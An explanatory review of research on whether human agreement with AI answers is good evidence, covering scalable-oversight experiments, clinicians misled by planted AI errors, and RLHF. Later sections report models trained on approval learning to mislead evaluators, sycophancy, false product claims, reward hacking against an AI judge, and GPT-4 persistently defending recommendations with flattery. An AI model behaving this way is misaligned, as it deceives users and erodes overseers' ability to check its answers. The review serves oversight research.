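Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants had reason to believe that GPT-4 was probably right. They may have grown more confident in its conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims, including true claims that did not settle the question.

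Recchia and colleagues also asked participants to explain their reasoning, and many had counted finding no contradictions as support for the AI's answer. One wrote that nothing had specifically disputed the answer, so the AI had to be correct. Another barely understood a legal question after researching it and deferred to the AI on the grounds that it was usually right.

Finding no contradictions can be evidence that an AI's answer is right, but its strength depends on how often the search would have exposed a mistake. Suppose research exposes 30% of the AI's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding no contradiction is then 100/70, or about 1.43, times as likely when the AI is right as when it is wrong, so it should raise a 75% probability that the AI is right to about 81%. If research exposes only 10% of wrong answers, the probability should rise only to about 77%.

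So a careful evaluator can reasonably become more confident in a particular wrong answer, but average confidence in wrong answers should fall. In the example with 30%, confidence rises from 75% to 81% for the wrong answers that the search misses and drops to zero for those it exposes, for an average of about 57%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they were giving too much weight to what they found or failed to find.

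Confirmation bias is a plausible reason for this, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. The material was also difficult, and a person who knows little about surgery may read a sentence that contradicts the AI without noticing the contradiction. To separate these explanations, researchers could show some participants the opposite answer before they looked up the same question. If their confidence in that answer also rose, the answer they saw first would be shaping how they read the evidence.

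The guidance may have made matters worse by leading people to research the wrong things. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority, were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. One participant researched each suggestion to see whether the results matched the AI's answer, found that they did, and became more confident in a wrong answer.

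### An earlier and more hopeful result

Recchia and colleagues were following up an experiment in which talking to an AI had worked much better. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked participants to answer difficult multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable AI assistant built by Anthropic. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the participants and the assistant each scored 57.2% alone, while participants using the assistant scored 75.4%. Bowman and colleagues reported that participants cross-examined the assistant and learned to trust its facts more than its long chains of reasoning.

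Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that longer conversations with the assistant were associated with lower accuracy on these questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants in the original data were most accurate when they did not consult the assistant.

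Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The questions had four options, so people who scored 57.2% alone may have known about 43% of the answers and guessed the others. If they instead deferred to a model that was right on 57.2% of the questions they didn't know, they would score about 76% by this rough calculation, slightly more than participants achieved.

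In principle, the rule could therefore explain the whole gain, but it probably explains less, because the model is likely to do worse on questions that people also find hard. The link between long conversations and wrong answers is also only a correlation. People presumably talk longer about harder questions, and they might have done even worse on them without the conversation.

The design also made success easier. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn when to trust the assistant. Because the best unaided performer in each group of five did better than the model, they excluded that person, which left only four participants per task. They acknowledged both limits and did not consider their method good enough for high-stakes decisions.

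The gain from this rule shrinks as models correctly answer more of the questions their evaluators could answer themselves. Someone who follows the rule accepts every right answer and rejects a wrong one only if they know better. If the AI's mistakes are spread evenly across all questions and the person knows 43% of the answers, they accept 57% of its mistakes, so they are about 1.75 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. Once the AI correctly answers every question the person could, all its remaining mistakes are on questions where the person defers. The person then accepts every answer, right or wrong, so the ratio falls to 1 and they score exactly what the AI would score alone.

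### Checking evidence without seeing a verdict

This rule explains Bowman and colleagues' other task less well. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. They scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant, which scored 59.2% by itself. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on this task. Participants asked the assistant for quotations and looked for them in the story, so they could check its claims against an independent source.

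*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a similar kind of help at Google DeepMind. The researchers asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict. The researchers varied which parts of this work people saw and focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure and right only about 60% of the time.

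People who saw the reasoning and the verdict did better than unaided people when the fact-checker was right, but worse when it was wrong. Those who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the fact-checker was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided people, a difference that could be due to chance.

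Each sentence was either accurate or inaccurate, so these figures also show how often people's judgements matched the fact-checker's. The likelihood ratio of a match was about 1.9 for unaided people and 2.2 for those who saw the evidence. Showing people evidence without a conclusion therefore seems to have made them more accurate and their agreement no less informative.

The evidence no longer helped when Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice. This time, people were less accurate when shown the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence than when they had no help.

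### Mistakes the AI makes on its own

Jones and colleagues and Liu and colleagues assigned the AI a wrong answer to defend in their experiments. An arrangement in which one advisor argues for a single answer is called a *consultancy*, or an *open consultancy* if the advisor chooses the answer. Recchia and colleagues used an open consultancy, so the wrong answers were the AI's own mistakes.

A model may be less likely to abandon its own wrong answer than one it was told to defend, although GPT-3.5's answers varied enough that it sometimes corrected itself. If the model learned its mistake from a common misconception, an online search may turn up the same misconception and seem to confirm the answer.

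Mistakes that researchers insert can also be easier to check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to judge AI answers about science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong by design, and some participants could look for the correct information in the original article. An evaluator researching surgery or contract law may not know which source would settle the question.

How often the AI is wrong also matters. In many experiments with assigned answers, the AI is wrong half the time, so people who always defer do badly. Recchia and colleagues' participants could score 75% by always deferring, so deferring was sensible and they had less reason to keep looking for a mistake.

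Assigning an AI an answer to defend still allows a cleaner comparison of correct and incorrect answers, because the same AI can argue for either answer to the same question. An AI's own mistakes occur only on particular questions, which may be unusually confusing. Assigned answers are therefore better for testing whether being true makes an answer more persuasive, but studies of an AI's own mistakes better show how reliable an evaluator's agreement is in practice.

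### Repeating the experiment with a newer model

Both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments used models from 2023. A 2026 model would probably answer most of the same questions correctly, leaving too few mistakes to study. If it were right 98% of the time, it would get about one of 48 questions wrong. All 106 participants would be judging the same mistake, and the results would depend on the peculiarities of that question.

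Researchers would need harder questions on which the new model makes a range of natural mistakes, and would need to tell participants how often it is right on them. They would also need an answer key that does not rely on AI. Jain and colleagues expect such keys to become harder to collect as models improve, because experts may no longer be able to tell which answers are better.

A repetition should also randomly assign participants to a much larger group that researches the questions without seeing the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues had only ten people in this group and recruited them separately. Researchers would have to keep AI-written summaries out of the search results so that the group gets no help from AI.

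The most useful results would be the shares of right and wrong answers each group accepted before and after the research. Recchia and colleagues also recommend testing whether extra time makes evaluators more or less accurate when their initial belief is wrong. If extra time mainly helps them find more support for that belief, a longer review would make them sound more confident without making their agreement better evidence.

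## Doctors, consultants and question-answering teams

Recchia and colleagues' evaluators mostly checked subjects they knew little about, and a mistake cost them at most a bonus. Professionals might do better, because they know their field and have more to lose. Experiments with clinicians are a good test of whether knowledge helps, but a poorer test of whether high stakes help, because participants diagnose written cases and old scans, where mistakes don't harm patients.

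### Radiologists and planted errors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an influential experiment of this kind that Dratsch and colleagues ran in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated it. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to make the system seem credible, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

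Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Radiologists who rejected a wrong category may have chosen another wrong one, so the error rates are an upper limit on how often they followed bad advice. The likelihood ratio of agreement was therefore at least 0.99 for the inexperienced group and at least 1.5 for the most experienced.

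These figures don't show how many of the errors people would have made without advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares nine readers' assessments of the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it among inexperienced readers, and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group, the differences between groups are uncertain.

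### Physicians with language models

In both of those experiments, the AI gave a finding without a reason. A language model can also give reasons, and doctors can learn how such models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and criticising its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

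Physicians who received error-free recommendations gave the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations included errors. The second figure also covers three cases with good advice. If accuracy in those three was also 90.5%, it was about 62% in the three cases with flawed advice, and physicians followed the wrong advice at most 38% of the time. Agreement would then be at least 2.4 times as likely when the advice was right as when it was wrong. This estimate is rough, and it includes physicians who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

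Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recorded agreement directly by asking 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject 21 recommendations each, of which 11 were wrong by design. Participants accepted 83.5% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, so they were about 1.7 times as likely to accept a recommendation when it was right. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations. After each case, they learned whether the AI had been right and won or lost points accordingly. The sample came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked the participants' credentials.

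The way a model presents its answer may matter as much as whether it gives reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Any mistakes in these answers were ones GPT-4 had actually made.

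Radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. They agreed with more than 90% of its right diagnoses and 30.4% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 3. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses agreed with the first in 75–88% of cases when it was right and 63–80% when it was wrong, depending on whether the explanation was sound. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. Seeing alternatives named didn't protect these radiologists from accepting wrong answers in the way that reading an argument for each option may have protected Recchia and colleagues' evaluators.

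Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. Their evidence is weaker here, because radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong ones just as rarely (25–31%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. Each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so a few unusual cases could have shaped the results.

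### Doctors who answered first

Neither Spitzer and colleagues nor Choudhury and colleagues asked participants for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's, so their figures mix people who changed their minds with people who would have agreed anyway. Two dermatology experiments separate these two groups.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists rated images of 24 skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant. They then saw the AI's rating on the same slider, without reasons, and could change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 images.

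Most of the dermatologists hardly changed their answers. Those who started wrong switched to the AI's right answer in 10.0% of cases, while those who started right switched to a wrong one in 14.4%. Overall accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the harm, because Küper and colleagues counted the middle of the slider as wrong, so a dermatologist who only became unsure could count as misled. Still, although these doctors resisted the AI, their changes of mind were not good evidence that it was right.

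In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 dermatology physicians an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then answered again after reading CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

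When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35.4%). Physicians who initially disagreed were about 1.8 times as likely to switch when CORA was right. But the published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time overall, and it was right in 110 of the 127 switches (86.6%). A physician's switch therefore only offset their initial disagreement, leaving an observer about as confident in CORA's answer as before the physician was asked.

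The citations had a large effect on whether physicians followed CORA. When physicians thought that at least one source supported its answer, they adopted 76.9% of its right answers but also gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, a ratio of about 1.2 between the two rates. When they thought that no source supported it, they adopted 34.0% of its right answers and gave up their own correct answer in 2 of 25 cases, a ratio of about 4.3. The second ratio depends on just those two cases, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. They had good reason to value citations, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others.

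The table covers final agreement with the AI. Entries marked "at most" count every wrong final answer as agreement, because the published figures don't show which wrong answer people gave.

| Participants and advice | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | at most 80.2% | at least 0.99 |
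| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | at most 54.5% | at least 1.5 |
| Skin lesions, AI shown on a slider | 70.5% | at most 56.1% | at least 1.3 |
| Dermatology questions, answers with citations | 89.6% | at most 66.3% | at least 1.4 |
| Nurses and physicians, written cases | 83.5% | 50.0% | 1.7 |
| Radiologists, five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% | 0.9–1.4 |
| Radiologists, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% | 2.7–3.6 |
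| Radiologists, step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | 3.0–3.1 |

Most of these ratios are higher than the 0.93 to 1.16 that Shaw and Nave found among unpaid members of the public, although the tasks were very different. Professional knowledge seems to make agreement more informative, but clinicians still accepted a large share of the wrong advice in most of these experiments.

### How much experience helps

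The mammogram and aneurysm experiments suggest that experience protects people from bad advice, but the wider evidence is less clear. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found 11 studies that tested whether experts and novices act differently on an AI's recommendations. Four found that experts followed the recommendations less often, and seven found no clear relationship with expertise.

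Doctors who follow an AI less often are also not necessarily better at recognising its mistakes. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, more experienced dermatologists were less likely to be misled by wrong advice but also less likely to be corrected by right advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) found a similar pattern among doctors looking for signs of disease in the oesophagus. In 16% of cases they reached a wrong diagnosis despite a correct suggestion from the AI, and non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake when the AI was right.

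Doctors can leave a lot of good advice unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A physician who disagrees with a model may therefore simply have missed something the model found.

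### Consultants who challenged the model

Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick studied what happened when 72 Boston Consulting Group employees questioned GPT-4's answers. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

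When consultants asked for justification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 tended to defend its recommendation. It first added statistics that favoured its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of logical argument, claims to credibility and appeals to partnership. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, worries that users may accept an answer because the model has worn them down.

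The log is good evidence of how GPT-4 behaved in these conversations, but much weaker evidence of what caused that behaviour, because the consultants chose when to challenge it. Those who challenged it most may have received the worst answers or asked the hardest questions, and a longer conversation gives a model more opportunities to use every tactic. Some of the tactics would also be appropriate for defending a correct answer, such as showing a calculation when a consultant asks where a figure came from.

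Walsh doesn't report how often the consultants gave in, or whether they did so more readily when GPT-4 was right, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from the study. To get one, researchers could prepare right and wrong recommendations, randomly assign consultants either to challenge GPT-4 or to check its recommendations outside the chat, and compare how many right and wrong recommendations each group accepted. If GPT-4 defends right and wrong answers equally well, checking the figures outside the chat would be better, as the study's researchers recommend.

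### Quiz teams that used AI well

The most favourable results come from a quiz tournament studied in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-three experienced quiz players, in nine teams, chose their AI teammates from 16 systems. On the questions relevant here, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw two AIs' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, and discussed what to submit.

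The teams' first answers were right 42.6% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.4% of the time. An AI picked at random would have been right 59.2% of the time. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.7% of the cases where it could have corrected them, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong AI answer in 1.5% of the cases where they could have. Gor and colleagues conclude that the players' main fault was relying on AI too little.

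Both error rates leave out cases where a team had no answer of its own and adopted a wrong one from an AI, because the team neither rejected good advice nor abandoned a correct answer. Teams had no answer, or weren't confident in one, about half the time, and they then adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of cases. The AI was right in 73.4% of these. If the two AIs count as a single advisor, even teams that refused only wrong answers would have accepted about 86% of the wrong answers, so agreement could be at most 1.16 times as likely when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Adopting the answer was still usually a sensible way to score points.

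The teams' resistance also weakened when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. More than 10% of teams with a correct answer then abandoned it. When one AI repeated a team's mistake and the other gave the correct answer, the team failed to take the correct answer 60.7% of the time. In both situations, people were misled because they treated agreement as evidence.

Medical students also gained from discussion. Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Is More Than Performance*, had students answer multiple-choice medical questions, discuss them and answer again. In groups of three without AI, average accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.2%. It barely changed among students who answered twice without discussion. Other students discussed questions of their choice with GPT-4-Turbo. In these pairs, the partner with the lower initial score, usually the student, improved from 52.7% to 81.3%, and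 the higher-scoring partner from 76.7% to 82.6%.

The model's answers also improved, so some of the students must have told it something useful. Even so, agreement between student and model may have become weaker evidence that an answer was right. Before talking, GPT-4-Turbo was right about 75.6% of the time and the students about 53.7%. If their mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they both gave independently would be right about 92% of the time. If they agreed on everything afterwards, their shared answers would be right only about 82% of the time, although they would share many more right answers.

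### Why the results differ

The quiz players and medical students often knew things that the AI did not. The quiz's question writers had looked for topics on which people and AI have different weaknesses. Sheffer and colleagues estimated how much a pair could gain if each partner deferred at the right levels of confidence. The gain was 7.3 percentage points for a student and a model, but only 0.3 points for two leading models, whose knowledge overlapped heavily. Pairs of models did no better after talking than their better member did alone.

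Evidence helps only if people can judge whether it supports the answer. In the quiz, explanations that cited specific clues helped teams abandon wrong answers. But players were also drawn to explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, although these features were poor signs that an answer was right. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could examine whole sources and still gave up correct answers when a citation appeared to support CORA.

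Quiz teams also learned which AIs to believe. When their two AIs disagreed, they picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 87.5% later, although the topics also changed between rounds. They had repeatedly watched the same AIs succeed and fail. By contrast, Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had seen only ten suggestions, all correct, before the errors began, so they had good reason to trust the AI, even though that trust turned out to be misplaced. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians, like laypeople, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, so a track record may not help unless the errors are obvious.

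The effect of time is harder to determine. Quiz teams could discuss an answer before submitting it, but the trained physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case and wrong advice still worsened their diagnoses. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit, but the groups saw different cases, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the deadline.

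What to conclude from a professional's verdict depends partly on how often the AI errs, even if the professional judges equally well. Suppose a radiologist accepts 92% of an AI's right diagnoses and 30% of its wrong ones, roughly as in the step-by-step group. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the radiologist's rejection lowers the probability that the diagnosis is right to about 31%. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same rejection lowers it only to about 85%. A hospital that let the radiologist overrule the more accurate AI would replace more right diagnoses than wrong ones, but one that ignored the rejections would miss the real mistakes the radiologist found. A hospital would do better to treat a rejection as a reason for another test or a second opinion.

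## Models trained to win human approval

In the experiments described so far, researchers measured people's agreement with a finished model. Developers also use people's approval to train models, which may teach a model to give answers that people accept more often, whether or not more of them are right. People's agreement can then lose much of its value as a check on the model's answers.

### How approval becomes a training target

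The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one in each pair.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to predict how much people will like an answer, and gives each answer a score.
3. The developers adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before.

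In the second step, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, that corresponds to a 73% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The formula that converts scores into probabilities has no term for correctness, so if people prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model will learn to score it highly.

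Developers can also skip the third step, have the model write several answers to each question and show the user only the one the reward model scores highest. This method, called *best-of-N*, is easier to work through by hand. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 35% are plainly wrong and 5% are wrong but look right. Suppose also that people approve of 70% of the right answers, 20% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the wrong ones that look right, and that the reward model ranks the three kinds by approval rate.

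| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer is right | People approve overall | Approve when it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is right after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% | 29% | 2.43 | 79% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 85% | 0.83 | 77% |
| 16 | 44% | 81% | 90% | 0.78 | 38% |

Choosing among four answers mostly removes plainly wrong ones, and accuracy improves. With sixteen, there is a 56% chance that at least one answer is wrong but looks right, and when that happens, such an answer is selected. Approval rises as the number of answers grows, so a developer who tracked only approval would pick the least accurate of the three systems.

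People in this example approve of right answers more often than wrong ones on average, 70% to 29%. The selection fails because a few wrong answers that look right rank above the right ones. If people approved of those wrong answers only 65% of the time, right answers would rank first, and choosing from sixteen would almost always produce a right answer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. Let g be 1 if an answer has some bad trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Choosing the best of N answers changes the frequency of the trait by

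N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait tends to occur with high U^(N−1). As N grows, U^(N−1) shrinks towards zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so only those answers matter. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar result for the training step, where stronger optimisation corresponds to a larger N.

### When the model comes round to the user

The bad trait Shapira and colleagues had in mind is *sycophancy*, in which a model endorses a user's false belief. The user will naturally agree with such an answer, but an observer who treats that agreement as evidence for the answer counts the user's original opinion twice.

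It is less clear how strongly people reward sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers and found that the preferred answers were only modestly more validating than the rejected ones. In two of the collections, people often favoured validation, while in the third, from annotators in five countries, it often counted against an answer. This weakens the explanation that models flatter people because people generally choose flattery. But optimisation can amplify even a slight preference for validation.

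Feedback from ordinary users has its own problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in public use, reports that users often don't press the thumbs-up button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, and tend to press it at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The developers used predicted thumbs-ups only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers, and decided against training the chatbot on them directly.

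People may not notice when a record of their preferences is wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped annotators' stated preferences, and the annotators did not notice. Reward models learned the resulting errors with no visible change in the standard measures of their quality.

### Human evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were the first to directly measure how approval training affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, evaluators saw which of two answers to a question about a long passage the model had chosen, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could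 run their own tests.

The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in this kind of reading and 10 students who knew the programming language well. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had produced each answer. The answer keys came from readers with no time limit and from large sets of program tests.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and once with one trained on people's judgements of arguments in this task. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they approximated human approval by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks evaluators had made in a pilot study.

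Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the table, arrows point from the values before training to the values after it.

| | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 2.14 → 1.42 |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 2.44 → 1.54 |
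| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 3.38 → 2.09 |

The last column assumes that evaluators accepted every right answer, but they didn't. Wen and colleagues don't report how many right answers were accepted, but the error rates allow a rough estimate. If half of the reading answers and 35% of the programs were right, which is about how accurate the models were, the ratio fell from 1.4 to 1.05 with the general reward, from 1.35 to 0.74 with the task-specific reward and from 2.2 to 1.2 for programming. These estimates don't exactly reproduce the reported rises in approval, partly because the acceptance figures cover only questions that both versions got wrong. But they suggest that an evaluator's approval lost most of its value as evidence after training, and that with the task-specific reward it may have become evidence against the answer.

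Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, they accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence, and on the programming task they accepted more with 75% confidence. Carelessness doesn't explain the mistakes, since evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for most evaluators (between 71% and 90%, depending on the task and the reward).

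To find out whether the imperfect reward was to blame, Wen and colleagues trained another version of each model using the answer key, rewarding only right answers and fully working programs. Evaluators then judged 160 of the original 250 questions for each task. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, whereas the imperfect reward had raised approval with little improvement in correctness. Acceptance of wrong answers also increased much less than it had with the imperfect reward. On the reading task, evaluators more often said they were unsure, because training with the answer key had done nothing to make the explanations convincing.

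### How typical was the training?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious criticisms of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They report that the code cut the reading passages very short during training. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. Neither model could therefore learn which answers were correct, and the training could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded.

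Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the full passages and a newer model that could process them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. The programming task was less affected, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut short. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defends the limited information as realistic for human evaluation.

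The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their findings don't change the result that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but they cast doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such a model. Wen and colleagues' numbers are best taken as showing what can happen when the source of approval cannot check the facts. With a better-informed reward, the same method can make a model more accurate.

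### Approval before and after the outcome is known

Two studies from 2025 used AI raters for the training. In the first, *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. A language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. One version of the chatbot was trained on choices made right after the conversations, and the other on choices made after the simulated customer had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the feature the customer wanted.

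The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people. Their satisfaction right after the conversation was almost identical, at 3.74 out of 5 for the version trained on immediate approval and 3.69 for the other. But they made much better purchases with the second version. On a scale where an unsuitable product scores −1, buying nothing scores 0 and the cheapest suitable product scores 1, they averaged −0.16 with the first version and 0.43 with the second. When they learned what they had bought, satisfaction with the first version dropped to 2.65, while satisfaction with the second barely changed, at 3.71.

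Liang and colleagues found that people's immediate ratings of the version trained on outcomes were correlated with how well those people had actually done. They found no significant correlation for the version trained on immediate approval, even though its raters came from the same pool and answered the same question about the same kind of advice.

The same group's *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how training for immediate approval changed a chatbot's claims about products. Before training, a Llama 3 model said that a product had the desired feature in 87.5% of cases where it did and 11.8% of cases where it didn't, so the claim was about 7.4 times as likely when true. After training, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%, a ratio of only 1.4. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had it 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9% before training. The researchers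 concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. All the raters were AI, including the language model that classified the claims, so the result doesn't measure how many people would have believed them.

### Training with an opponent

A model is *reward hacking* when it earns more reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is given, without doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent could prevent this. (RLAIF is RLHF with feedback from an AI.) They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The reward came only from the judge's verdicts, and the researchers used the answer key only for monitoring.

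When the model trained alone, the judge approved more and more of its solutions, but the share that were correct rose for a while and then declined. The judge's verdicts also matched the answer key less and less well. In the other arrangement, the same model also acted as a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the share of correct solutions remained near its peak.

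Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. The critic raised the peak by only about two points. It matters more that accuracy with the critic held up after the peak, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic helped only after the researchers limited its criticism to 150 words or fewer. In early trials without a limit, it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's own biases. The researchers warn that the limit may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one, but in a preliminary test this sped up the reward hacking. This matters because human feedback usually takes the form of such comparisons.

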